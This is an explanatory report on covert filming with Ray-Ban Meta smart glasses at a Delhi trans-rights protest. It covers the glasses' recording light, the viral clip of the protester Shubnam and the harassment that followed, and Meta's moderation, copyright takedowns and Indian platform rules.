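# Smart glasses used to film protesters in India

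## What are smart glasses, and can people nearby tell when they are recording?

On 29 March 2026 an online prankster wearing Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses secretly filmed Shubnam, a transfeminine protester, at a trans rights protest at Jantar Mantar, the site near Parliament where most authorised protests in Delhi take place. On 20 July a senior police officer wore smart glasses at the same site, during a sit-in led by the Cockroach Janta Party over exam irregularities (the CJP protest). Karen Rebelo reported both events in *First a prankster, now a policeman* for the Indian news site Newslaundry.

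### Two kinds of glasses

Smart glasses are spectacles with a built-in camera, microphone and computer, usually linked to a phone. Consumer models such as the Ray-Ban Meta take photos and video, make calls, translate conversations and answer spoken questions about what the wearer is looking at. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, makes the Ray-Ban Meta with EssilorLuxottica, the parent company of Ray-Ban and Oakley. The two companies released their first model in 2021.

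Face-matching glasses are police equipment that compares the faces in view with a police database. The Indian company AjnaLens supplies them to Delhi Police. Outlook Business, citing The New Indian Express, reported that police glasses at a Jantar Mantar protest combined facial recognition with video analytics and thermal imaging. It also noted that these glasses are unrelated to Meta's product. Delhi Police denies any unlawful surveillance and describes filming at protests as routine.

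Consumer smart glasses give the wearer a video of a stranger, while face-matching glasses are meant to give an officer the stranger's name. Coverage tends to conflate them because both appeared at Jantar Mantar within four months. Seeing an officer in smart glasses does not show which kind they are. Rebelo did not name the make that the officer wore in July, so that sighting alone cannot establish that the glasses matched anyone's face.

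The rest of this section concerns the consumer kind.

### From the glasses to Instagram

The wearer starts a recording by tapping a button on the frame or giving a voice command, according to Meta's *Privacy, built in every pair*. The camera sits in the frame at eye level and films roughly what the wearer faces, so the wearer does not have to raise a phone or point anything. Microphones pick up the sound. A small white LED on the front of the frame, the recording light, blinks during recording.

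The 2021 model limited each clip to 30 seconds, according to ITPro's *Irish DPC threatens probe over Facebook's Ray-Ban smart glasses*. Meta's current privacy guidance gives no maximum length for the newer models and says only that the light blinks throughout the recording.

The recording stays on the glasses until the wearer imports it to a phone, or until the phone imports it automatically if the wearer has turned that setting on. It then appears in the phone's gallery, and the wearer can trim it, caption it and post it to Instagram at any time (the Delhi prankster waited nearly two months). Fortune (2026) reported in August that the glasses can also livestream directly to Facebook and Instagram, so an audience may be watching before the person being filmed knows there is a camera.

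Meta launched its glasses in India in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Disney songs, a 'covert' Khan Market video & a legal notice* (2026). *An Indian Trans Person's Harrowing Encounter Fuels Backlash Against Meta* (Rebelo, 2026) put the starting price of the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta at Rs 22,400 (about $232) and of the second generation at nearly Rs 40,000. It also reported that Meta was aiming the newer model at affluent Indians, with the cricketer Virat Kohli promoting it. The sportier Oakley Meta HSTN followed in December 2025, starting at Rs 41,800, according to Sify.

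Few sales figures are available for India. Hindustan Times reported that sales of Meta's glasses had risen over the past year, but gave no count of pairs sold. The closest available figure is for a domestic rival, B by Lenskart, which drew more than 30,000 preorders, according to *Is someone recording you?* (Mago and Choudaha, 2026). Madhyamam cited estimates that about seven million people worldwide bought Meta's glasses in 2025, compared with two million in the previous two years combined.

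### The recording light as a warning

The recording light warns bystanders only if it comes on whenever the camera does, and they see it and know what it means. Meta's case is strongest on how the light is engineered. Meta (2026) explains that the light blinks briefly for a photo and continuously during a video, and that it has no off switch. The company tested different brightness levels so that people could see the light in daylight. From the second generation of glasses onward, the camera shuts off if the glasses detect that something is blocking the light. Meta considered a warning sound but rejected it as impractical at a distance, so only the wearer hears the shutter noise. Meta also fairly points out that phones and action cameras have no such light.

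Mago and Choudaha, who work on communication policy at National Law University Delhi, add that South Korea requires stronger recording alerts on devices with cameras, while India has a regulatory gap. The recording light on smart glasses in India therefore depends largely on the manufacturer.

Research on smart glasses is growing fast. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 papers, 103 of them published in 2024 or later, and names privacy and social acceptability among the constraints on everyday use. Yet no published experiment seems to have measured how often bystanders notice the recording light on current models. The available evidence consists of a good survey of opinion, some experiments on older hardware, and many anecdotes.

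Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran the survey in mainland China. They questioned 293 people as bystanders and 232 as wearers (current or potential), after showing everyone photographs of where the light sits and explaining what it signals. Even so, only 41.3% of the bystanders and 35.3% of the wearers considered such lights sufficient. Their reasons were spread quite evenly:

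| Objection to the light | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| Too small, easily overlooked | 41.6% | 43.1% |
| Invisible in bright surroundings | 38.6% | 34.1% |
| Means nothing to people who don't know it | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| Wearer can deliberately cover it | 41.3% | 30.6% |

The participants judged a light in a photograph and did not have to spot one in a street, and over 80% of them had a bachelor's degree. Their judgements may well overstate how effective the light is, since a stranger at a protest isn't told where to look.

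An older experiment tested whether people notice the camera itself, rather than a recording light. In *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind* (2020), 90 people watched a video, shot from a passer-by's point of view, of someone wearing camera glasses, and another 90 watched a similar video of someone wearing a GoPro, a small, undisguised action camera. In the GoPro group, 78 people agreed that the camera was easy to notice, compared with 14 in the glasses group. Most people may therefore have no reason to look for a light, because they have not realised that there is a camera. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) summarises earlier work by Koelle and colleagues, whose participants found LEDs too subtle and much preferred a physical shutter that covers the lens.

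The anecdotes mostly point the same way:

- Brian X. Chen of the New York Times shot 200 photos and videos in public with an earlier Ray-Ban Meta model, on trains and in parks, and nobody looked at the light or challenged him, in a passage that Pixel Envy's *Meta's Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public* quotes.
- The BBC spoke to women whom wearers had filmed, and none had noticed the light, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.
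- The YouTuber Ryan Osmond tried the glasses on the public and found that people mostly could not tell when they were recording, as Columbia Journalism Review reported.
- Owners of the glasses, in the YouTube videos that *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025) analysed, described the light as hard to notice in daytime and easier at night. Many bystanders did not know what it was for, perhaps because people expect a recording light to be red.

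None of this evidence shows how often bystanders notice the recording light. Chen did not ask the passers-by what they had seen, and people may notice a light and politely ignore it. Women who learn later that somebody filmed them covertly will mostly be women who missed the light at the time. The University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026) has the same problem. It gives early findings from 350 public Instagram videos and describes the filming as difficult for bystanders to detect, but wearers are less likely to post a video of someone who spots the light and walks away.

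By contrast, a Tom's Guide reporter found in *This is the blink-and-you'll-miss-it sign that Meta glasses are recording* that the light was bright enough in daylight to be noticeable to someone who knows where to look. This is compatible with the evidence above. Someone who owns a pair, stands close and faces the wearer can probably see the light. A protester in a sunlit crowd, with phones up on every side and the wearer perhaps standing at an angle, is much less likely to see it, though nobody has measured how much less likely. Rebelo's reporting also does not establish whether the light was visible to Shubnam, who noticed the prankster's friends filming with a phone.

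Some wearers cover or disable the recording light. The BBC found several online videos explaining how, and Wired found a TikTok user who charged $120 a pair to disable it. In July 2026 Meta announced an update that disables the camera when the glasses detect physical damage to the light. Meta also removes advertisements for tampering services and takes the sellers to court. In August, Schenck (2026) reported in *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* that the check for a blocked light had always contained a simple gap, and that Meta was sending out a fix. An updated pair is therefore harder to misuse than a pair was in March 2026, when the prankster filmed at Jantar Mantar. There is no public evidence that he tampered with his.

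### When the camera works without the light

Meta's descriptions of the light contain a qualification that is easy to read past. The light signals that the glasses are capturing content "for your gallery", meaning photos and videos that the wearer could keep and share. The camera has another use. A wearer can look at a menu or a landmark and ask Meta AI, the company's assistant, a question about it, and the glasses then briefly switch on the camera to answer. Kimery (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses privacy defense falters*, reported in September that this sort of AI feature can analyse the surroundings without triggering the light. Longer "live AI" sessions are different: there the light stays on throughout, according to a question-and-answer sheet that Meta prepared for shop staff. (The same sheet advises staff to acknowledge customers' worries honestly and then shift the focus to photo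 privacy and the light.)

When the light on the glasses is off, the wearer is not saving a video to the gallery, but the camera may still be on.

The glasses also send material off the device when the wearer says "Hey Meta" and asks the assistant a question. They record the voice and any background sound, and take an image if the question concerns something in view. Meta's systems process these and return an answer. Meta says that it automatically blurs faces and number plates in such images and does not save them to the wearer's gallery. Under Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), the company stores voice recordings and transcripts by default for up to a year and lets trained reviewers listen to some of the recordings, with the pitch altered. If the glasses activate by mistake, Meta keeps that recording too, and deletes it within 90 days of detecting the error. Any of these recordings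 may include the voice of a bystander talking nearby.

Julia Lindblom, an investigative journalist at the Swedish newspaper Göteborgs-Posten, reported that workers in Nairobi had come across intimate recordings from the glasses, including nudity, sex and visits to the toilet. They worked for Sama, a contractor that labels data for Meta to make its AI more accurate. Göteborgs-Posten and Svenska Dagbladet broke the story together, and according to Madhyamam it led to a class action in the United States and an investigation by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office.

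Meta says that media stays on the user's device unless the user shares it, and that contractors sometimes review what people share with Meta AI, after filtering to protect privacy. Lindblom's findings do not flatly contradict this, but they raise the question of what counts as sharing. Lindblom told Rebelo that asking the assistant a question can trigger the capture and transmission of audio, images or video. A wearer who asks what is written on a jar may not realize that this can send Meta a picture of the kitchen. The filtering also has limits, since blurring a face leaves the body and the room visible. Bystanders have not agreed to any of this. Lindblom notes that they have no account or contract with Meta, and usually no opportunity to object or ask for deletion.

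Meta may make recording harder for people nearby to notice. In July, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company was testing prototype "super-sensing" glasses, which would collect sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds so that the wearer could later ask about their day. Executives had discussed leaving the recording light off while those features run, though the plans could still change. *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in late October about the risks to users and bystanders, and asked for a reply by 25 November.

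### Can Meta's glasses identify a stranger?

As of early December 2026, the glasses cannot identify people by themselves. According to Meta's sheet for shop staff, the Ray-Ban and Oakley models have no facial recognition, which is software that turns a face into numbers and compares them with stored faces to find out whose face it may be.

Meta had taken steps towards adding face recognition. In June 2026 Wired found code in the glasses' phone app for an unreleased feature, internally called NameTag, that was apparently designed to identify people in the camera's view. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) relayed that core parts had been in the app since as early as January, that the feature did not appear to be active, and that Meta said it was still only exploring the idea. *VICTORY* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026) reported that Meta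 removed the code within days. It was published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group that had campaigned against the feature. Meta had not launched the feature by early December.

The lack of a built-in face-search feature offers limited protection, because wearers can run their footage through other software. MacRumors (2026) recounts that in 2024 two Harvard students paired Ray-Ban Meta glasses with an outside face-search service and identified strangers on the Boston subway. Mago and Choudaha add that the students' system also retrieved phone numbers and addresses from public databases. A wearer who films a protest could do something similar at home with the saved video. This would take more effort than using a built-in feature, which deters some people, but Meta cannot remove the option with an app update.

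### What blind people use them for

The same function that sends images to Meta makes the glasses valuable to blind people. Ashka Goyal, a 20-year-old from Raipur who lost her sight, lives on her own in the UK and studies at the London College of Fashion. She uses the glasses to read labels, choose her outfits and film videos for her Instagram page. A doctor affiliated with the National Health Service recommended them in March 2026 and had her try a pair on. Goyal told Rebelo that they work far better than the OrCam MyEye Pro, a specialist device she had bought for 450,000 rupees. A second-generation Ray-Ban Meta costs less than a tenth of that in India.

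Meta has also partnered with Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind and partially sighted people to sighted volunteers by live video. The app has more than 900,000 blind and partially sighted users, most of whom may never have used smart glasses.

Apar Gupta, founder director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in Delhi, rejects the accessibility argument. He told Rebelo that marketing does not turn the glasses into an assistive device when their core function is the surveillance of people. This seems wrong as a description of how Goyal uses them, but it is a better criticism of the design, because nothing in Goyal's account depends on other people failing to notice the camera. The 2020 experiment also concerned a camera meant to help blind people, in that case to detect pedestrians. The group that saw the inconspicuous glasses was slightly less comfortable than the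 group that saw the GoPro, both with being recorded and with a camera that saved nothing.

A more obvious warning need not make the glasses less useful to blind wearers. In the Chinese survey, 71.7% of bystanders and 58.6% of wearers favoured adding a sound. A sound could alert a blind bystander close by, who would miss even a bright light, though Meta may be right that the sound would not carry far.

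## What happened to the protester who was secretly filmed in Delhi?

### The bill behind the protest

People gathered at Jantar Mantar on 29 March 2026 to protest against the Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Amendment Bill, which Parliament had passed four days earlier. The bill rewrote a 2019 law that defined a transgender person as anyone whose gender did not match the one assigned at birth. The 2019 law expressly covered genderqueer people, as well as trans men and trans women who had not had surgery or hormone treatment. It also gave everyone it recognised as transgender a right to "self-perceived gender identity".

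The amendment deleted that right and replaced the broad definition with a list. Under the Ministry of Law and Justice's *The Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Amendment Act, 2026* (2026), the term covers people born with certain variations in their sex characteristics, members of traditional communities such as hijras and kinners, and people forced into a transgender identity. The Act excludes people with "self-perceived sexual identities" and treats them as never having been included. Anyone applying for a certificate of identity must now go before a medical board, and the district magistrate considers the board's recommendation before deciding. Hospitals must also send the authorities the details of patients who have surgery to change gender.

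Virendra Kumar, the minister for social justice, made the government's case in a statement attached to the Lok Sabha's *The Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Amendment Bill, 2026* (2026). He argued that the old definition was too vague to identify the people who most needed help. He said the law should protect those who face severe exclusion for biological reasons, and that nobody should gain its benefits through personal choice.

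*Issues for Consideration*, an analysis by the independent non-profit PRS Legislative Research, contrasted this with a 2014 Supreme Court ruling that deciding one's own gender is part of personal liberty. It also questioned how a medical board could tell whether someone belongs to the hijra or kinner community, since membership is social, not medical. Officials had rejected 5,566 applications for certificates by 11 March, and neither the old law nor the bill gave those applicants a way to appeal.

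Trans groups objected to losing self-identification and to who would decide for them instead. In Outlook's *'Who are they to decide who I am?'*, community members warned that the changes would give the state and families more control over trans people and threaten their safety and livelihoods. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the bill a major reversal of hard-won rights and quoted the activist Akkai Padmashali, who said politicians without a basic understanding of gender were making laws for trans people.

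The speed of the bill's passage added to the anger. Kumar introduced it on 13 March. The Lok Sabha, the lower house, passed it by voice vote on 24 March during an opposition walkout, according to queerbeat's *How the BJP government bulldozed opposition to the Trans Bill*. The article also reported that members of the government's statutory advisory council on transgender people had disowned the bill. The upper house passed it on 25 March (South First, 2026). Gaysi Family's *The Bill That Wasn’t For Us But Was About Us* counted 28 members who spoke across the two debates, 20 of them against the bill. Opposition parties had asked for a select committee to examine the bill.

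Hundreds of people protested at Jantar Mantar the next day, according to ThePrint's *‘Give us poison’* (2026). The remaining hope was that President Droupadi Murmu would refuse to sign the bill. The News Minute's *Regressive trans law gets Presidential nod despite protests* reported that more than 100 lawyers urged her to withhold assent, and The Wire covered a memorandum requesting that she send the bill back to Parliament. She signed it into law on 30 March, the day after the 29 March protest.

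### The encounter

Shubnam, a graphic designer and artist, came to the protest with a shaved head, wearing a turquoise-green sari. The organisers had assigned volunteers to discourage filming, because many people there were not publicly out.

The man wearing the Ray-Ban Meta glasses was a little-known Instagram creator who calls himself Parley and specialises in pranks meant to anger people. During a brief exchange, Shubnam swore at him and told him to go away. Shubnam later explained that they had lost their temper when they saw three of Parley's friends recording with a phone. Shubnam did not know that Parley's glasses were also recording.

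Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation described the encounter as baiting with hostile questions. Rebelo did not reproduce the questions, and Parley did not respond to her request for an interview, so the public account of what provoked the outburst comes essentially from Shubnam. There is stronger evidence that the glasses were used. Rebelo and ThePrint both identified them as Ray-Ban Meta, and when Rebelo asked Meta about the case, its spokesperson defended the recording light and did not dispute that the glasses had made the video.

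The organisers' precaution depended on volunteers noticing cameras. A volunteer can ask someone to put away a phone, but has little reason to approach a man in ordinary-looking glasses. The glasses recorded Shubnam objecting to the friends' phone. The phone may have drawn attention away from the glasses, whether or not Parley intended it to.

The glasses also recorded other people, including Nipunika Sachdeva, who works for the youth media platform Youth Ki Awaaz and had come to support the protest. She appears briefly in the clip. There is no report that the clip outed anyone in the background, but the volunteers were there to prevent that.

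### How the clip spread

Parley posted an edited version in late May, and Shubnam learned of it from a text message on 26 May. The new law had come into force the previous day, according to SCC Online's *What Has Changed for Transgender Persons in India?* (2026).

The published accounts disagree about how long Parley waited. Rebelo (2026), in *An Indian Trans Person’s Harrowing Encounter Fuels Backlash*, an article for Tech Policy Press, placed the upload in late May but also "three weeks after the protest". Both cannot be right, because 29 March to 26 May is 58 days, which agrees with the "nearly two months" in her Newslaundry report. The "three weeks" may be a mistaken reference to how long the clip then stayed on Instagram.

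Instagram's recommendation system showed the post to a large audience, and transphobic comments and memes followed. Some people joked about Shubnam's shaved head by making AI images of Shubnam as a character from a Hindi cartoon. Several Hindu nationalist accounts downloaded the clip and reposted it on X, which Rebelo thought looked like a call for mass bullying. The clip also reached YouTube and, according to Sachdeva, Reddit.

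Instagram at first refused to delete the clip, but did so in late June, when it had more than five million views. YouTube removed it in July after a copyright claim by Shubnam, by which time it had 9.8 million views there. The two counts add up to nearly 15 million views, but the number of viewers is smaller, since one person may watch a clip more than once. The total excludes views on X, where the clip was still up in July, and views of an unknown number of copies and memes elsewhere.

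In an hour-long YouTube livestream, Parley complained to his followers that the accounts that had copied "his" video were getting more attention from it than he was. That livestream is the closest he has come to responding publicly, and he seems to have published no later statement about the protest.

### What it did to Shubnam

The harassment soon spread offline. "I'm being clocked everywhere now," Shubnam told Rebelo, using a word that often means recognising someone as trans. They said people knew them from the meme. People now stared at them with either a smirk or angry intolerance.

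A man in Shubnam's neighbourhood remarked, after they had walked past, that people like them wanted a lot of freedom. He had evidently recognised them even though they were not dressed as they had been in the video. They were wearing a T-shirt and shorts, which they put on to go to the nearby dairy shop, and had not yet gone out in a sari since the clip appeared.

Strangers also asked Shubnam whether they were "that CJP person", although Shubnam had never attended a protest by the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP). Some viewers seem to have confused the protest Shubnam did attend with the party's first big gathering, probably because of the timing. That gathering took place at Jantar Mantar on 6 June, while Parley's clip was still spreading, and other videos mocking queer people came out of it.

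Shubnam said that finding a home is hard for trans people, and that the search and the move had already drained them before the video "overloaded my brain". They did not say that a landlord had turned them away because of the video. The only evidence for these effects is what Shubnam told one reporter, but nobody has publicly disputed it, and recognition by strangers is to be expected after so many views.

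Shubnam was wary of completing a cyberbullying complaint because it meant visiting a police station, and they avoid officers as far as they can after bad experiences with some of them. A later case suggests that this caution was reasonable. Rhiya Ahir, a model in Mumbai, faced online abuse after becoming well known for a photograph of her blocking a police van full of detained students. She told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), that on the day she complained to the police about the abuse, officers filed a complaint against her for joining the protests.

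Shubnam instead asked a lawyer and the Rati Foundation, a civil society organisation that works on online image abuse, to help get copies taken down, but new ones kept appearing.

### Shubnam's reply

About two weeks after the clip went viral, Shubnam posted a video on Instagram. (Newslaundry's "two weeks after the incident" must count from the upload, because Shubnam did not know about the recording until then.) They explained what had provoked them and said Parley had filmed them without consent. They reminded viewers what the protest had been about and argued that the episode showed why trans people needed legal protection.

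The Act still makes it a crime to verbally or emotionally abuse a transgender person, punishable by six months to two years in prison. But it protects only people who meet the new definition. On the text alone, that definition appears to exclude a transfeminine person who was not born with one of the listed variations, belongs to none of the listed communities and was not forced into their identity.

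According to ThePrint's mid-June opinion piece *Queer protesters refuse to be a meme* (2026), which spells their name "Shabnam", Shubnam had never appeared on social media before but felt forced to do so to reply. Far fewer people saw Shubnam's reply video than Parley's, so most people who watched the outburst probably never heard the explanation.

In a separate post, Shubnam shared an illustration that called Meta's product "pervert glasses". By July many Indian Instagram users had taken up the phrase, and in August Hong (2026) used it in *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed*, published in the American magazine Fortune. Shubnam meant more by it than voyeurism. They told Rebelo that the glasses pervert a shared understanding of privacy, in which a public space belongs to everyone in it, so no single person can claim the right to record the others at random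 and feed their images into a database.

A Change.org petition, *Ban the use of Meta AI glasses in public and private spaces*, opened with an account of a creator who had secretly recorded queer people at a protest against the trans bill and whose footage was then used to humiliate them. It did not name Shubnam or Parley, but the account matches their case.

### Mockery before the glasses

Videos like Parley's had appeared before. According to ThePrint, influencers post clips of queer people with slurs, spiteful commentary and comic sound effects after many pride marches and protests, and organisers often warn people about this beforehand. A similar incident followed Delhi Pride in early 2026. Harshit Singh, an artist who later went to the CJP protest, said YouTube removed a video from that event only after people tagged the company 2,000 times.

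Two videos from the CJP protest on 6 June are useful for comparison because nothing in ThePrint's account suggests that either was filmed with a hidden camera. In one, a man from an outlet called 99 Khabar asked Ujjwal Singh, a 19-year-old who had just finished school, a question containing a slur. Ujjwal raised a finger and rejected the word. The man's videos usually drew a few thousand views, but this one passed 7.8 million within about a week.

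The other relied on deceit. A presenter from The Pamphlet introduced herself as an ally, hugged Ujjwal and Harshit and wished them a happy Pride Month, then published videos mocking them and a third trans person. Harshit had spoken to her at length about student suicides and a broken system, but she cut all of that and kept a moment when Harshit did not know about a jailed activist. A video mocking Ujjwal had 4.6 million views on The Pamphlet's Instagram page.

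After the two videos went viral, Ujjwal was thrown out of their home. This is more severe than any consequence Shubnam has described, and the 99 Khabar video had more views on Instagram than Parley's clip is known to have had there. ThePrint's piece is openly partisan and relies on the people in the videos, but its figures show that mockery of queer protesters could reach millions without smart glasses. Not all the hostility came from the political right. On 10 June, The Statesman's *'Man on Monday, woman on Tuesday'* (2026) reported a backlash against a spokesperson for the Cockroach Janta Party itself, who had dismissed gender-fluid identities in an Instagram post.

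The glasses took away Shubnam's chance to respond to the camera. Ujjwal could see that someone was filming and decide how to answer. Harshit was misled about the purpose of the interview, but could still have declined to give one. Shubnam could refuse to be filmed by the phone, but not by the glasses. The glasses may have made little difference in Shubnam's case, since Parley's friends were already filming and might have captured much the same outburst without them. They would matter more when the wearer comes alone, because there would be no phone for the protester or a volunteer to notice.

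### Since July

Another covert recording became public within days of Newslaundry's report. On 26 July an Instagram creator posted a reel of a man at a café in Khan Market, an upmarket shopping area in Delhi, filmed with Ray-Ban Meta glasses. It drew more than 419,000 views in ten days, according to Outlook. The man sent the creator and Meta a legal notice with free help from the Internet Freedom Foundation. A legal notice is a formal demand that usually comes before a lawsuit, although ThePrint's headline, *Delhi man sues Meta over smart glasses* (2026), described it as suing. A counsellor at the Rati Foundation told Rebelo about a creator who had used smart glasses to record a street conversation with college students, some of them minors.

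Shubnam does not appear to have brought their own case. The law they were protesting against is in force, but trans activists and organisations have challenged it in the Supreme Court. Hindustan Times' *In Supreme Court, govt flags concerns over gender self-identification* (2026) reported that in August the court was considering how to protect people who already held transgender identity cards, while the government warned against self-identification. The court was still hearing the petitions in early November, according to Hindustan Times' *New plea in Transgender Act case before SC invites censure* (2026).

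## Why did the video stay online for weeks, and how was it removed?

When Instagram users in India reported Parley's clip, they got an automated reply saying it did not break the Community Standards, Meta's rules on what people may post. LGBTQIA+ groups kept up the pressure, and in June Instagram deleted the clip without announcing it. Meta does not appear to have explained the reversal.

The video probably stayed on Instagram for three to five weeks. Rebelo said Instagram deleted it three weeks after it was posted, but also said this happened in late June, which is slightly inconsistent. Shubnam heard about the clip on 26 May, and three weeks after that is 16 June. If Instagram deleted it in late June, it had been up for at least 26 days, and longer if Parley posted it before Shubnam heard about it.

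Instagram also kept promoting Parley to people who had complained about him. Nipunika Sachdeva, who appears briefly in the clip, reported it and was then shown more of his reels.

### Did the clip break Meta's rules?

Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy gives private people more protection than public figures, and children the most. For private individuals, Meta undertakes to remove content "meant to degrade or shame". Shubnam was a private adult when Parley posted the clip, and several parts of the policy could have applied:

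- Everyone is protected from "statements of inferiority about physical appearance". Private adults are also protected from edits that draw negative attention to a physical feature. Neither rule requires the target to make the report.
- Private adults are protected from expressions of contempt or disgust and from claims about their gender identity, but they "must self-report".
- Private adults who report it themselves are also protected from "unwanted manipulated imagery" and from comparisons of their looks with a fictional character's. This closely matches the AI memes of Shubnam, though not the clip itself.

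An ordinary adult therefore has to report some kinds of abuse themselves. Meta will also accept confirmation from an "authorized representative", which presumably could be a lawyer or a support organisation. Reports from strangers are not enough, however many there are.

The best defence of Instagram's first decision is that the reports Rebelo described came from other users. No published account records whether Shubnam reported the clip too. The clip also shows Shubnam swearing at Parley, so a system that checked only the words spoken might have mistaken Parley for the target.

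But the rules on physical appearance did not depend on a report from Shubnam, and ThePrint's opinion piece described the video as mocking how they looked. Instagram's automated reply told users that there was no violation. If Instagram needed to hear from Shubnam, it could have told users that, and they could have passed the message on.

A report from the target might not have worked either. The man filmed at a café in Khan Market in July reported the video of him, and Instagram also told him it broke no rule, according to ThePrint. Instagram reportedly deactivated the creator's account for a time, then restored it with the video still there.

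The first decision on Shubnam's clip was probably wrong under Meta's policy. No outlet has described Parley's caption and edits in detail, so it is hard to be more certain.

The policy also leaves a gap for people in Shubnam's position. It treats adults who become famous "through involuntary means" as a limited kind of public figure. As written, they keep the protections concerning appearance but lose those against contempt and claims about gender identity. A person filmed in a clip that spreads widely enough could therefore have less protection against the abuse that follows.

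None of these rules depended on whether the target knew about the camera. Meta has since moved closer to dealing with covert filming. Sataua (2026) reported in *Instagram cracks down on growing ‘pervert glasses’ problem with Meta Ray-Bans* that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, promised in July to take down content that takes advantage of people and harasses them. The newest version of the policy also protects private adults from "harassing pranks", which describes Parley's genre well. The older version did not include this protection, and it is unclear when Meta added it, so the rule may not have been in force when Instagram first judged the clip.

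How well Meta enforces this is unclear. The Next Web's *Meta is banning the ‘pervert glasses’ creeps from Instagram* reported that the company would not explain what counts as a violation. In August, *A Month After the Crackdown, Instagram Still Has Dozens of Meta Glasses Prank Videos* (Reeves, 2026) reported that Meta said it had removed thousands of posts. But Business Insider had found dozens of harassing videos still up, and several came down only after it pointed them out to Meta. Reeves rightly objects that the number of removals means little unless we know how many such videos were posted.

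### The copyright claim on YouTube

Instagram did not act on reports, and neither did YouTube or Reddit, though Sachdeva had thought they might. YouTube removed the original video in July, after Shubnam made a copyright claim. It left up Parley's livestream about the clip and did not answer Rebelo's questions.

A copyright claim can succeed where a harassment report fails because refusing it carries more legal risk for the platform. To act on a harassment report, a platform has to judge whether a video is abusive, and it can usually decide that the video is acceptable with little legal risk. In the United States, where YouTube is based, a platform can avoid liability for a user's copyright infringement if it removes the material promptly after a valid notice, and it doesn't have to settle who owns the work first.

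The uploader can then send a counter-notice, and the platform normally restores the video unless the claimant goes to court. Parley, who works under a pseudonym, would have had to give his legal name and contact details to send one. There is no report that he tried. India has a similar procedure under its Copyright Rules, 2013. The platform blocks the material within 36 hours and may restore it after 21 days if the claimant has not obtained a court order.

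It is far from clear that Shubnam owns any rights in the clip. Indian law normally gives the copyright in a film to its producer, the person who takes the initiative and responsibility for making it. Appearing in the footage does not make someone an owner, and filming in secret does not obviously prevent the person filming from owning the copyright. On that reading, Parley owns the copyright.

Performers have separate rights in India, including a right to control recordings of their performances, but an angry reply to a stranger is hard to describe as a "performance". Cindy Lee Garcia had a more natural claim in the American case *Garcia v. Google*. She had been tricked into acting in an anti-Islamic film and asked the courts to have it removed from YouTube on copyright grounds. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that she was unlikely to have a copyright in her few seconds on screen.

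The basis of Shubnam's claim is not public. It might have had a simpler basis, for example if the upload included a photograph or video that Shubnam had made. The removal shows only that YouTube acted on the claim.

If Parley does own the copyright, he is also the person best placed to have the copies removed. His livestream suggests he minded the copies mainly because they drew traffic away from him.

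### The copies that remained

The clip was still on X when Rebelo's articles appeared in July. No published account records whether anyone complained to X about it, or what X replied. Deleting a video from one platform does not remove copies on others, and someone generally has to find and report each copy.

Rebelo reported that Shubnam spent weeks working with a lawyer and the Rati Foundation to get the video removed. An organisation like Rati can at least help the person in the video search through the abuse. It may also be able to confirm to Meta that a post is unwanted, because Meta has a provision for authorised representatives.

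In Rati's other smart-glasses case, the street conversation with college students, platforms removed the video because it involved minors, although it was not obscene. This account comes from one unnamed counsellor, who did not specify the make of glasses or how long the removal took, but it suggests that platforms will take down an ordinary conversation when a clear rule applies. Meta's policy requires adults like Shubnam to report contempt or claims about their gender identity themselves, but does not require this of children.

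### What Indian rules required

The Indian government had shortened the deadlines for handling complaints three months before Parley posted the clip. The deadlines come from the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021), which apply to "intermediaries", services such as Instagram that carry other people's content. The changes took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Bar and Bench (2026). MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of answers from the same ministry, gives the old and new limits:

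| What the platform receives | Before | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A general complaint from a user | 15 days | 7 days |
| A request to remove content of a kind the rules prohibit | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| A court order or a reasoned order from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |

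A complaint about Parley's clip best fits the 36-hour limit. Prohibited content includes material that invades another person's privacy and material that insults or harasses someone because of their gender.

The two-hour limit might cover some of the AI images of Shubnam as morphed images, but the rule mentions morphed images as a form of impersonation, and few people would mistake a cartoon character for the real Shubnam. The 2026 amendment also requires platforms to act quickly on complaints about unlawful AI-generated content. According to SCC Online (2026), this requirement covers only material that appears real and could pass for an actual person or event, so it probably excludes cartoonish memes. The law firm Freshfields adds that services offering tools to make such content must warn users that their identity may be disclosed to victims if they misuse the tools.

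The 36-hour limit only requires the platform to resolve the complaint, which it can do by rejecting it. An automated refusal sent within minutes would arguably comply. The rules define a grievance as "any complaint", including one about content, so a report through Instagram's menu may count. They also require platforms to appoint a grievance officer, and no published account mentions a complaint to Instagram's officer.

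Anyone unhappy with the grievance officer's decision has 30 days to appeal to a government-appointed Grievance Appellate Committee, which aims to decide within another 30 days. There is no report that anyone appealed over Shubnam's clip, and an appeal might well have taken longer than the campaign did.

A platform that breaks the rules risks losing its "safe harbour", its legal immunity for what users post. This risk is serious for a company, but it helps someone like Shubnam only if they are prepared to go to court.

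### Is Meta responsible?

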